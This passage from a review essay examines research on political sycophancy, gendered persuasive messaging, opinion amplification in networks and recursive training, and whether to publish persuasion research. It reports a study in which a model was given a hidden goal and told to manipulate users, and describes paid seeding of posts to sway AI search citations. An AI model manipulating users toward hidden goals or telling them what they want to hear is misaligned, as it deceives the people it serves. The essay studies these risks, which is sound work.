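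These comparisons need the kind of control that Roy's persuasion experiment lacked. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models for errors of judgment such as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Adding a biased user message increased the bias in six of the eight, by 0.022 to 0.051, from starting levels between 0.342 and 0.437. Comparison with a neutral message showed that, on average, the increase came from having a user message at all, and the biased content tended to reduce it. Without that comparison, the increase would have looked like sycophancy.

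### Who does the model think is asking?

Most audits of political bias tell the model nothing about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that this omission is not neutral. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the Political Compass Test, a political quiz from the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. All six models leaned left on all three tests.

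The next test used the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Each question came with a sentence about who was asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The test measured whether the model's answer to each question was closer to those of Democrats or those of Republicans.

| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats (range across models) |
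|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| No information | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

They measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how many answers would have to move along the scale of options, and how far, for one set to match another. Here it ranges from 0 to 1. The conservative introduction moved the models' answers 0.060 to 0.092 closer to Republicans' answers, while the progressive one moved them only 0.003 to 0.017 closer to Democrats'. On average, the rightward shift was eight times as large.

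Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume that an unidentified asker wants a left-leaning answer. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. The figure was 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When they asked the models to describe the unidentified asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic.

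This evidence is suggestive, but there is a simpler explanation. A model that leans left by default and adjusts its answers to suit anyone who names a side would also shift further to the right, because it has more room to move in that direction. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six, and interpret this as accommodation to the audience. But a model that starts further left also has further to go to reach any given point on the right. The models' own default answers could also have influenced their guesses about what the asker wanted.

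Another of their checks is evidence against the idea that the presumed auditor explains most of the lean. When they introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, the answers moved by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. If the models had leaned left mainly because they were adapting their answers to an academic, introducing the asker as a retiree should have changed the answers more.

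The models may also have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Models readily adopt such roles. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) assigned the partisan identity to the model itself, and its endorsements of messages became polarised. But *Framing the Narrative* still found shifts when it put the user's politics in a biography, which is harder to mistake for an instruction. Every model with enough data moved left for a user described as liberal, and stated ideology mattered far more than race, gender, age or education.

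The earlier finding that models lean left still holds when the asker gives no political information. A habit of agreeing with statements does not explain this lean, at least on the Political Compass Test. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 right-leaning statements in the test and 20 left-leaning ones, so a model that agreed with everything would score right of centre.

However, a single score is a poor guide to what a particular user will see. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), DeepSeek-R1 moved from −1.26 to +0.73 when the asker was a conservative Republican. Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because a new version might score closer to the centre either because its default answers have changed or because it infers a different kind of asker. An audit should therefore vary the asker's identity and report both the default score and how far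 it moves. All three sets of questions were multiple choice, so it is unclear how much of this applies to essays and other writing tasks.

### Whose arguments a model accepts

A model that accommodates its users may accommodate some more than others. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested how readily four openly available models from the Qwen and Llama families adopted a user's argument. They rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org as conversations with a model, and ran about 150,000 more with simulated users. Language models judged whether each reply challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the user's argument, and the researchers counted the last two as adoption.

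People on the left usually defend left-wing positions, so a model that prefers those positions will seem to prefer left-wing people. To separate the two preferences, the researchers made simulated users of every political outlook defend both sides of each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. A left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, the first because it burdens workers and the second because the state is overreaching. When users defended the same position, the models adopted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users', and 27.5 points more often than radical-right users'.

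The gap remained when two opposing users took part in the same conversation. Sycophancy towards whoever is speaking doesn't easily explain this. The result is also consistent with Törnberg and Schimmel's, since a model can shift its answers a long way towards a conservative user's views and still agree with conservatives less often than with progressives.

The users' politics showed in their arguments, so the experiment changed the argument as well as the user. The point about workers may have influenced the models more than the one about state overreach, regardless of who made it. Putting opposite political labels on the same argument would show whether the speaker's politics matter.

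Training text can create or remove the gap. Elbouanani and colleagues further trained copies of two Qwen models on matching articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from the developer of Grok. In the smaller model, left-wing users' advantage over right-wing users was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. In the larger model, it was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia.

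The study also counted amplification directly. In the rebuilt debates, the models challenged the user in 62.8% of their final replies and amplified the user's claim in 0.7%. With simulated users who chose their own side, they amplified it in 15.3%. The simulated users were told to keep pressing their case for five turns, whereas the people on Debate.org had been arguing with someone else. Persistent users may therefore get much more amplification than users who make a point once and stop.

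### The same request for a man and a woman

A model can also change its text to suit the recipient. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, gave 13 models 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments, each with a woman as the recipient in one version and a man in the other. Asked to persuade a sibling to learn a language together, Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother that it could be a game-changer for their careers and to a sister that they would spend quality time together.

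GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 features, such as warmth, directness and appeals to logic. It scored each feature from −3 to +3, where a positive score meant that the text shown first had more of it, and then scored the pair again in the opposite order. If the warmth score was +2 with the woman's message first and −1 with it second, the final score was (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5, meaning that the woman's message was warmer. The difference for each feature is the average of its final scores over all requests. A model's total gender gap is the sum of the absolute values of the 19 differences.

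All 13 models showed broadly the same pattern. Texts for women were more affectionate, polite, emotional and focused on relationships, while texts for men were more direct, logical and focused on goals. In the personal messages, GPT-5 had a significantly larger gap than the older GPT-4.1. The total ignores the direction of each difference, so even a model whose texts did not depend on gender would score above zero by chance.

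In Llama 3.3's political arguments, "family" and its variants appeared 62 times for women and 32 times for men. "Freedom" appeared 14 times for women and 35 times for men, and "innovation" appeared 2 times for women and 27 times for men.

The overall pattern is well supported. The judge's results hardly changed when the researchers replaced gendered words with neutral ones, and human readers saw the same tendencies across the whole set of texts. But the readers often disagreed about individual pairs, and the judge had instructions to avoid calling two texts equal where possible, so many of the differences are probably slight.

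Refusal rates also differed by the gender of the audience. GPT-5 refused 84.7% of the requests for arguments aimed at women and 69.3% of those aimed at men, so it wrote half as many for women. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 46% for women and 40% for men. Pauli and colleagues left both models out of their analysis of the arguments, so the analysis misses this form of unequal treatment.

### Scoring words, style and force

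In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages for or against fossil fuels, aimed at men or women in four age groups. For 48 of the messages, Islam gave the models only the audience's age and gender and which side to take. For another 1,320, Islam also gave them a region of the United States and a theme, such as patriotism or health. Islam scored the messages in three ways.

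The simplest is to count words from a list, such as words about leadership or warmth, and compute an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (listed words ÷ other words, for men) ÷ (listed words ÷ other words, for women)

Islam adds 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. If "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives for men and 10 of 600 for women, the ratio is (26 ÷ 476) ÷ (11 ÷ 591), or about 2.9, though the paper gives 2.47. In the 48 short-prompt messages, the ratio for assertive words such as "ambitious" was 4.0 for GPT-4o, 1.4 for Llama and 4.2 for Mistral. Each ratio compares only eight messages for men with eight for women, so a few words could change it considerably.

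The ratios for age have a more serious problem. For warm words in GPT-4o's messages, they are 1.5, 4.5, 12.1 and 6.3 for the four age groups from youngest to oldest. Each ratio is supposed to compare one group with the other three combined, so they can't all be well above 1, just as four people can't all be taller than the average of the other three. The calculation must contain an error.

Islam measured style with a classifier that rates how formal a text is. All three models wrote less formally for young adults than for older groups, but only Llama wrote significantly more formally for women than for men.

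The third score is meant to capture how forceful a message is. It adds three parts:

- agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) ÷ (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)
- certainty = (words like "will" and "must" − words like "might" and "could") ÷ the total of both
- commands = 0.1 × the number of commands

A message with three high-agency verbs and one low-agency verb (0.5), one word of certainty and three hedges (−0.5), and two commands (0.2) would score 0.2.

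| Model | Force, messages to men | Force, messages to women | Certainty, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.33 | +0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.12 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.17 (not significant) | +0.12 |

The differences in certainty are all statistically significant, but each is only about 0.3 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. All three models used slightly more commands in messages to women, which doesn't fit the idea that these messages were gentler throughout. Age had no consistent effect on force. GPT-4o and Llama were most forceful with people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral with those over 65.

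Part of the difference in certainty may come from the word list, which counts "can" as a hedge. One message to women ends "Together, we can power progress", which most readers would call a rallying cry, yet the message gets the lowest possible score for certainty. Islam did not test the messages on readers, so we don't know whether messages with higher force scores are more persuasive.

Islam concludes that added context widened the gaps between groups, but the study's design doesn't establish this. Islam measured style and force only in the messages with context, and used different word measures for the messages with and without it. Testing the claim would require equal numbers of messages with and without context, all scored the same way.

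### Isn't this just good communication?

A good writer adapts to the audience, and would write differently for a child and a professor. The models in both studies of recipients were also doing roughly what the researchers had asked. Pauli and colleagues' prompt described the model as a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups, and Islam asked for targeted messages. The strongest evidence of stereotyping is therefore in the personal messages, where the user mentioned a female coworker only to say who would receive the message. Even there, the description of the rhetorician invited some tailoring.

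Whether an adaptation is useful depends partly on whether it accurately reflects the group's preferences. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer a warm message to a factual one. A model that writes warmly to every woman and factually to every man will suit 55% of people, only slightly more than the 50% it would suit by choosing at random. It also turns a 10-point difference between the groups into a 100-point one, which is bias amplification relative to the real population. Neither study measured what men and women prefer, so their results don't show how much of the adaptation was accurate.

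The recipient's own preference matters more than the group's average. If a user says that his sister is an engineer who likes figures, the model should rely on that and largely ignore her gender. Researchers could show recipients both versions, without revealing which the model wrote for whom, and ask which they would rather receive. They would have to measure persuasion separately. Pauli and colleagues did not test which style persuades better.

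Finally, both recipients should get equally good reasons. This requirement matters most because a worse argument leaves someone less able to decide, whereas a difference in tone may be harmless. In one of Pauli and colleagues' examples, a student asks a teacher to hold class outdoors. Llama 3.3 wrote to a male teacher that this would help the class connect theory with real-world observations. It wrote to a female teacher that it would be a breath of fresh air and a wonderful experience, and mentioned learning only in general terms. In another example, the text for men arguing that 16-year-olds should vote included the fact that many people of that age already work and pay taxes. The version for women left this out, though it is just as true of girls. To check for these differences systematically, researchers could reduce each text to a plain list of its reasons, remove signs of the recipient's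 gender, and have people rate the lists.

The same requirements apply when a model adapts to the user's politics. A model that explains a carbon tax to a conservative with examples from business helps that person understand it. If the model also changes its answer about whether the tax would cut emissions, it is telling the user what they are likely to want to hear.

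## Amplification over repeated rounds: social networks and training on model output

Most of the measurements so far cover a single step, such as one edit or one conversation. A small slant could grow or level off over many rounds, as people respond to one another's edited posts or as developers train new models on the output of old ones.

### How edited posts affect a social network

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied the effect on social networks with a set of equations. They started from a standard account of how groups form opinions, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 and which other researchers have since tested in experiments with people. Everyone begins with an innate opinion, scored from 0 to 1. In each round, everyone reads their neighbours' posts and forms a new opinion:

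new opinion = s × innate opinion + (1 − s) × weighted average of neighbours' posts

Here s is stubbornness, the weight people give to their innate opinion. Each weight in the average is how much one neighbour influences the reader, and these weights add up to 1.

In the standard version, a post expresses its author's current opinion, x. Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI system that edits the post before anyone reads it:

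opinion in the edited post = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

The AI's neutral point, ν (nu), is the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is the strength of its pull towards that point. The neutral point need not be 0.5. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, the AI changes a post at 0.40 to 0.44 and a post at 0.90 to 0.89. This is like giving everyone an extra neighbour who always holds the opinion ν.

The one-off bias is the average change in opinion if the AI edits everyone's innate opinion once, so it is a directional shift. It equals (1 − m) × (ν − average innate opinion). With the same AI and an average innate opinion of 0.45, it is 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035.

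Now suppose s is 0.3. In the first round, people read posts that are 0.035 too favourable on average and give them a weight of 0.7, so the average opinion rises by 0.0245. They write their next posts from this new opinion, and the AI edits those too. Each further rise is 63% of the one before, because the editing preserves 90% of a rise and readers give the result a weight of 0.7. The rises of 0.0245, 0.0154, 0.0097 and so on add up to 0.066, so the average opinion starts below the midpoint and ends above it, at 0.516.

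The long-run shift is larger than the one-off bias by this factor:

(1 − s) ÷ (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

For s = 0.3 and m = 0.9, this is 0.7 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.9. If people are less stubborn, with s = 0.1, it is 0.9 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.7, and the average opinion ends at about 0.62.

The network can also dampen the bias. The factor is above 1 only if m(1 − s) is greater than s. When m = 0.9, this requires stubbornness s below about 0.47, and at s = 0.5 the factor is 0.91.

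The factor is highest for the gentlest edits, so a high factor can come with a small shift. If m were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the factor at s = 0.3 would be only about 1.1, but the one-off bias would be 0.175 and the long-run shift 0.19, nearly three times as large as with the gentler edit. Studies of this kind should therefore report the size of the shift as well as the factor.

The formula holds exactly only under four conditions:

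- The edit follows the straight-line rule above.
- The AI edits everyone's posts.
- Everyone is equally stubborn.
- Each person's total influence on others equals everyone else's. Friends who influence each other equally meet this condition, but a celebrity with a million followers does not.

Under the straight-line rule with m below 1, the AI always draws opinions closer together, so the formula can describe slant but not the exaggeration on both sides that Röttger and colleagues found in writing assistance.

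### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions by running simulations on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. For each topic, they estimated the shape of the edit from the changes Gemma 3 12B made to human-written text. Some users always had the AI edit their posts and the others never did. The users' opinions were invented, and each user started near 0.25 or 0.75.

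In one set of runs on abortion, 40% of users started in favour and the average stubbornness was 0.3. Without the AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. It became more favourable as more users had the AI edit their posts. The researchers then fixed the share of AI users at 60% and varied stubbornness and the initial balance of opinion. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, and was largest when the two sides were almost equal in number and the AI favoured the smaller one.

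The figure of 8.9 is a maximum, not a typical result. Under the formula, a factor that high requires stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, no matter how gentle the edit is. The simulations don't meet the formula's conditions, so this is only a rough guide, but the highest factors probably come from simulated people who keep very little of their original opinion.

The average opinion settled in every network, although some individuals in the Twitter and Google Plus networks kept changing their minds indefinitely. In a further version of the model, people became less stubborn when their neighbours disagreed with them, and used the AI less as their opinions became stronger. Tsirtsis and colleagues report a larger shift when stubbornness responded less to disagreement and AI use responded more to opinion strength. This is surprising, because under the main equations both changes should weaken the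 AI's influence, and the paper does not explain it.

### Which assumptions matter, and how to test them

The result depends most on the assumption that people keep moving towards whatever they read. In the equations, readers take an edited post at face value and give it the same weight whether they nearly agree with it or find it absurd. Real readers may ignore people they disagree with, or discount posts that sound machine-written. The equations also leave out news, events and conversations elsewhere, which could outweigh a small shift. A round has no fixed length, so it is unclear whether the shift would take weeks or decades.

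Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. One is that the AI changes what an author's neighbours read but has no direct effect on the author. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with an opinionated model changed what people said they believed. If authors come to agree with the edited versions of their own posts, the shift will be larger than estimated.

The result also depends on the assumption that everyone uses an AI with the same lean. If the tools leaned in different directions, their effects would partly cancel out. The tested models had similar leans, so this assumption is more realistic than it sounds.

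Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform. It should randomly assign whole communities rather than individuals, because one person's edited posts also reach that person's friends. Some communities would get an ordinary editing tool, some a tool that preserves stance scores, and some no tool. Researchers would then survey members' opinions privately every few weeks, including members who never use either tool. If the network amplifies the bias, private opinions will eventually shift by more than a single edit shifts a post, and non-users' opinions will shift too. Posts alone would not be enough to measure this, because they include the latest edit. In the example above, posts end up at 0.545 on average and opinions at 0.516.

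The equations also predict that if a platform withdraws its tool, as LinkedIn did, the average opinion will drift back to where it started, because innate opinions never change. With s = 0.3, 70% of the shift would remain after one round and 49% after two. A permanent shift would mean that the equations leave out something important, such as people coming to see their new opinion as their own.

### A political slant that grew over generations

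Slant might also build up when developers train a model on text generated by an earlier one. Most research on this kind of training is about model collapse, in which the output loses variety and eventually stops making sense. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether political slant grows as well. The study used GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

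The researchers began with 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and trained GPT-2 on them to produce "generation 0". This model wrote a synthetic version of every article, and the researchers trained generation 1 on those versions. They repeated this process up to generation 10. A classifier labelled the articles from each generation as left, centre or right.

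| Model | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before any extra training | 46.8% |
| Generation 0 | 53.7% |
| Generation 6 (the peak) | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, with 10% real articles in each round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, with all earlier training data kept | 42.7% |

The slant increased even when the training articles were balanced, and kept increasing until generation 6. The last two rows show two of the three countermeasures, both of which brought the right-leaning share below its level in generation 0. The third was to train the model for five times as long on each set of articles so that it would copy them more closely. This slowed the growth of the slant at first but failed in later generations, and the writing deteriorated further.

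The text was often too broken for the labels to mean much. By generation 10, one article about immigration was largely the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still rated it right-leaning with 58% confidence. The classifier had performed well on real journalism, but nobody knows how accurate it is on text like this. GPT-2 also produced the most likely continuation every time, which can turn a slight lean into a consistent one and probably made the slant worse.

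### Is growing slant separate from declining quality?

Wang and colleagues argue that slant and model collapse have different causes, so preventing one doesn't necessarily prevent the other. In a second run, they trained generation 0 only on centrist articles and kept 10% real articles in every round. The quality of the writing didn't deteriorate, but the share of centrist articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

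Whether that is amplification depends on the reference point. The model became more centrist than it was at generation 0, but never as centrist as the human-written articles, all of which were centrist. The real articles that the researchers kept adding were also centrist, so it isn't surprising that adding them failed to stop the rise. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, a company summary of the research, claims that none of the three countermeasures stopped the slant from growing, but it did stop growing in the balanced run.

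The researchers also checked whether changes in the weights of individual artificial neurons correlated with changes in slant and quality. Of the network's 9,216 neurons, 3,243 correlated significantly with slant, 1,033 with quality, and 389 with both. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate causes. However, this evidence is weak, because a 5% significance threshold would flag about 460 neurons even if none of them mattered, and nobody altered the neurons to see whether the slant changed.

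They argue on theoretical grounds that slant can grow without the random loss of rare content that usually explains model collapse. In a simulation with 100,000 data points per round, they gave more weight to points to which the previous model assigned a high probability. The average drifted from the balanced value of 0.5 towards 0.6, where the original model's bias lay. It did not drift when the weights were removed. The drift follows directly from the weighting rule, which makes whatever is already common more common in every round. The simulation shows that slant can grow this way, but not that training a language model works like this.

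### Gender gaps in a newer model

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* applies the same idea to gender stereotypes in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a more recent model with half a billion parameters. The model first trained on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. It then wrote new biographies and trained on them, repeating this for five rounds.

The experiment had four versions. The model either completed the openings of real biographies or wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. After each round, the researchers either continued training the same model or went back to the same earlier model and trained it on the new text.

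In the main test, the model read a real biography and chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap is the difference between its accuracy for men and for women in the same profession, combined over all 28 professions. The researchers also measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences (50% means no preference). A third metric, SoFA, measures how much the likelihood of a stereotype depends on which gendered group it mentions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

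| Model | Gender gap (points) | Stereotyped sentence more likely | SoFA score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.2 | 57.8% | 0.51 | 42.1% |
| Same model continued, real openings | 19.4 | 55.6% | 1.02 | 32.1% |
| Same model continued, three examples | 13.5 | 58.8% | 0.71 | 24.6% |
| Earlier model retrained, real openings | 17.9 | 56.3% | 0.66 | 39.1% |
| Earlier model retrained, three examples | 18.9 | 61.6% | 0.73 | 37.3% |
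| Human-written biographies only | 12.6 | not reported | not reported | 34.6% |

The last row is the most useful because it shows what happens when the model keeps training on the original human-written biographies, though for four further rounds instead of five. MMLU still fell to 34.6%, so much of the decline in the other rows probably comes from training repeatedly on a narrow kind of text. But the gender gap stayed between 11 and 13 points throughout, which is good evidence that the synthetic text caused the gap to widen.

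The paper's main claim is that bias increases before general ability declines. The first round supports this, since the gender gap widened by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four versions while MMLU scores fell by no more than 1.6.

In the version with the largest final gap, some professions changed much more than the average. The model initially recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses, and this difference grew to 43 points. For attorneys, where the alternative was "paralegal", men's advantage rose from 21 points to 49. Nurses, attorneys and pastors together account for more than half of the final combined gap, which squares each difference and so gives large ones extra weight.

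The other measures only partly agree. SoFA rose in all four versions, but the preference for stereotyped sentences fell in two of them. Judging from the published percentages, the second test probably used about 320 sentence pairs. That would give a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the test may be too imprecise to detect a trend.

In the version where the same model continued training on biographies written from examples, the gender gap peaked at 18.8 points in round 2 and then also returned almost to its starting level. The gap probably narrowed because the model got worse overall. By round 5, its MMLU score was no better than guessing and its accuracy at naming professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that guesses at random treats men and women equally, so researchers who looked only at the final round could wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

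Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is not a reliable check either. It improved in all four versions. GPT-2's perplexity also improved as its articles deteriorated, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

### Mixed data, filtering and larger models

In these experiments, a small model learned mostly or entirely from its own output. Developers of large models usually combine machine-written text with a great deal of human writing, which limits amplification much as stubbornness does in a social network. Suppose that 50% of human texts favour a policy, and that each model's output is 2 percentage points more favourable than the text it learned from. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, 70% of the tenth model's texts will favour the policy. If only a tenth of the training text is machine-written, the share will never exceed about 52.2%, and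 if half is, the limit is 54%.

Real training can produce more or less slant than this calculation suggests. Developers filter synthetic text, which could remove a slant or, if the filter favours confident writing, add one. Preference training comes later and may override what the model learned from the mixture. Some projects also rely heavily on synthetic text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, cite a culture-specific model whose fine-tuning data was more than half synthetic.

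Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran a more realistic experiment on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, adding fresh human text in every generation. In a test on ordinary tweets, quality and variety hardly declined over 20 generations when a sixteenth of the new text was synthetic. The losses grew with the synthetic share until it reached about half, then levelled off.

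They also trained models on tweets by US senators, in five mixtures ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. A model judge scored the output's political lean. Over the generations, neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones from both sides. The average lean weakened when the human tweets were strongly left-wing or right-wing, strengthened when they were moderately left-wing, and reversed when they were moderately right-wing.

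This pattern looks like a pull towards a fixed point somewhat left of centre, which is how Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the effect of an AI editor. If so, whether repeated training amplifies a slant depends on where the human text starts relative to that point, and GPT-2's rightward drift is not a general rule. The exact position of the fixed point is uncertain because the judge may have misplaced the centre.

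Li and colleagues provide some evidence on larger models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B but also GPT-4o-mini. They mixed real biographies with synthetic ones, which made up 5% to 50% of the total. Llama became better at identifying the professions of men and worse at identifying those of women, even when the synthetic share was small. The salaries it recommended rose for both sexes, but usually more for men. The bias in its hiring recommendations grew over several rounds of training.

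However, the researchers had deliberately prompted the model to write most of the synthetic biographies in a biased way. The results show that a modest share of biased text can affect a larger model, but not that such a model would produce the bias unprompted. One comparison suggests that it might, because training on biographies from a neutral prompt that didn't mention gender led to the largest disparities in hiring recommendations.

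Human text may also offset the model's slant less over time. The calculation above assumes that 50% of human texts will always favour the policy. If people increasingly publish posts that a model has edited, text that developers count as human will already contain some of that slant, and a low synthetic share will offer less protection than it appears to.

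## When a test of persuasive bias also shows how to misuse it

Suppose a research team tests five models with ten prompts on readers from eight social groups, and publishes a table of the average belief shift for all 400 combinations. A regulator can use the table to see which models need safeguards and which readers are most at risk, but a propagandist can use it to find the model, prompt and target group that produced the largest shift. Research that can be used for both protection and misuse is called dual-use research.

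Tools can be misused too. Röttger and colleagues trained a scorer to pick the least distorted of ten AI drafts, and someone could reverse its ranking to pick the most distorted one. That isn't very worrying, because it is easier to ask a model to exaggerate, and nobody has shown that exaggeration is what persuades readers. A scorer trained on belief shift itself, like the one in the large British chatbot study, is more worrying because it already selects what a propagandist wants.

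### A warning followed by advice

Roy opens the thesis abstract by warning that others could misuse the capabilities it examines, then calls misuse the main danger of persuasive models. Yet the results chapter gives a good deal of advice on persuading people. Roy recommends giving the persuader a persona that resembles the audience, choosing a model that exploits the resemblance well, and dividing audiences by how receptive they are likely to be. Roy also offers the ranking of models as a guide to choosing one for persuasive work.

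Roy intended the advice for legitimate uses such as marketing, teaching and therapy. A disinformation campaign could also follow it, and a warning at the start doesn't prevent that.

A campaigner who relied on these results would probably gain nothing, because the differences that Roy measured between personas and between the best persuaders were tiny, and all the readers were language models. Faults like these make a study a poor basis for both protection and propaganda. As measurements improve, they become more useful for both, so decisions about what to withhold matter more.

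### The case for publishing

People who want to influence what AI systems tell the public can already pay for help. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied ten AI search services, which answer questions by summarising web pages and citing them. They paid a vendor $14 to promote a research topic they had invented. The vendor put 13 posts on public websites, and within an hour one of the search services cited one of the posts. This was a single purchase, so it is little evidence of how often such vendors succeed, and the citation doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But if the researchers had not published, vendors would still have known what works, while the companies running the search services might not have.

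Defenders also need detailed results, not only averages. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether people are harder to persuade if they know that a chatbot intends to persuade them. The test needed issues on which chatbots do change minds, because otherwise there would be no effect for the disclosure to reduce. The study took 60 political positions from the 688 in the large British chatbot study, choosing four from each of 15 policy areas and favouring those that had shown large effects. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion on all 60 by an estimated 2 points or more, a more encouraging result for warnings than those of most earlier research. A campaigner could use the same data to choose issues.

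Publication also helps people find mistakes. The duplicated scores in Roy's thesis are visible only because the appendix prints the full tables. Akbulut and colleagues corrected some of their results on manipulative cues after discovering an error in how they had filtered the data. Errors like these are common enough that a secret evaluation would probably contain some too, and fewer people could notice them. This is especially important when a company tests its own product, because it has an interest in a reassuring result.

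### The case for holding back

The best argument for withholding the most persuasive prompt is that finding it costs money. Suppose ten prompts move readers by 5 points on average, and the best one moves them by 9. Those two figures give a regulator a fair idea of how serious the problem is, but a campaigner would still have to find the best prompt. That might take 500 readers per prompt, which at £2 a reader would cost £10,000 for all ten. If the researchers publish the prompt, the campaigner pays nothing, and the regulator learns little more.

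Withholding the prompt would hardly slow down a government or a large party, which could easily afford the £10,000. It would do more to slow down small groups and individual fraudsters. Developers could also use the prompt to check whether a safeguard works, but the researchers can send it to them without publishing it.

Trained models raise a similar concern. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that further training made small models as persuasive as much larger ones. People can run models this small on their own computers, where no company monitors how they are used, and nobody can recall the copies once they are public. Most of the readers in that study were language models, so the result may not hold for people. But it fits the British chatbot study's finding that training for persuasion helped openly available models more than commercial ones.

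A record of who changed their mind about what may not help a campaigner much. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, notes that tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference in the same British study. Protecting participants' privacy is a stronger reason to withhold that record.

The arguments for openness mostly concern methods, results and error rates, and the arguments for restraint mostly concern finished tools, so they conflict less than they seem to. The hardest decision is whether to publish results for individual issues, because these helped to test a safeguard but could help a campaigner just as much.

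### What recent studies released

In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, the researchers deliberately made a model behave badly. Akbulut and colleagues had people in Britain, the United States and India discuss a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up. A control group read cards that favoured one option.

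In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. The extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, so a test in one area does not reliably predict results in another.

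In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced the study for Google DeepMind and wrote that the company was releasing everything needed to repeat the human-participant experiments. In the paper, Akbulut and colleagues say only that they aim to release the data. Most of the materials, such as descriptions of imaginary investment funds, would not help a manipulator. The instructions to manipulate are more sensitive, but anyone can write similar ones.

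The paper also reports which manipulative cues were associated with more belief change and which with less. A manipulator would probably look for these results first, but they aren't a reliable guide, because the researchers did not assign the cues at random or adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) released far more in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, publishing all the code for a system that researches and delivers complete cases in the style of American school debating. They encouraged readers to run it. In 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, an AI judge gave the system 17 wins. The main text mentions other people's fears about superhuman persuasion but does not discuss how someone might misuse this system. The risk is probably low, since competitive debaters argue under specialised rules in front of expert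 judges, and nobody tested whether the system changes ordinary people's minds. But the paper would have been better with a paragraph explaining this.

Liu and colleagues took more precautions in their study of AI search. They also published their own posts about an invented concept, and eight of the ten services cited the posts within seven days. Because the concept was new, hardly anyone looking for real information was likely to come across it. The researchers then reported the weaknesses to the affected parties.

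Security researchers often give a company time to fix a fault before they publish it. The same approach would work for a prompt that makes a particular model write slanted text, because the developer can retrain the model. It would not work for a discovery about which arguments people find convincing, because there is no equivalent fix for readers.

### What AI persuasion has achieved outside the laboratory

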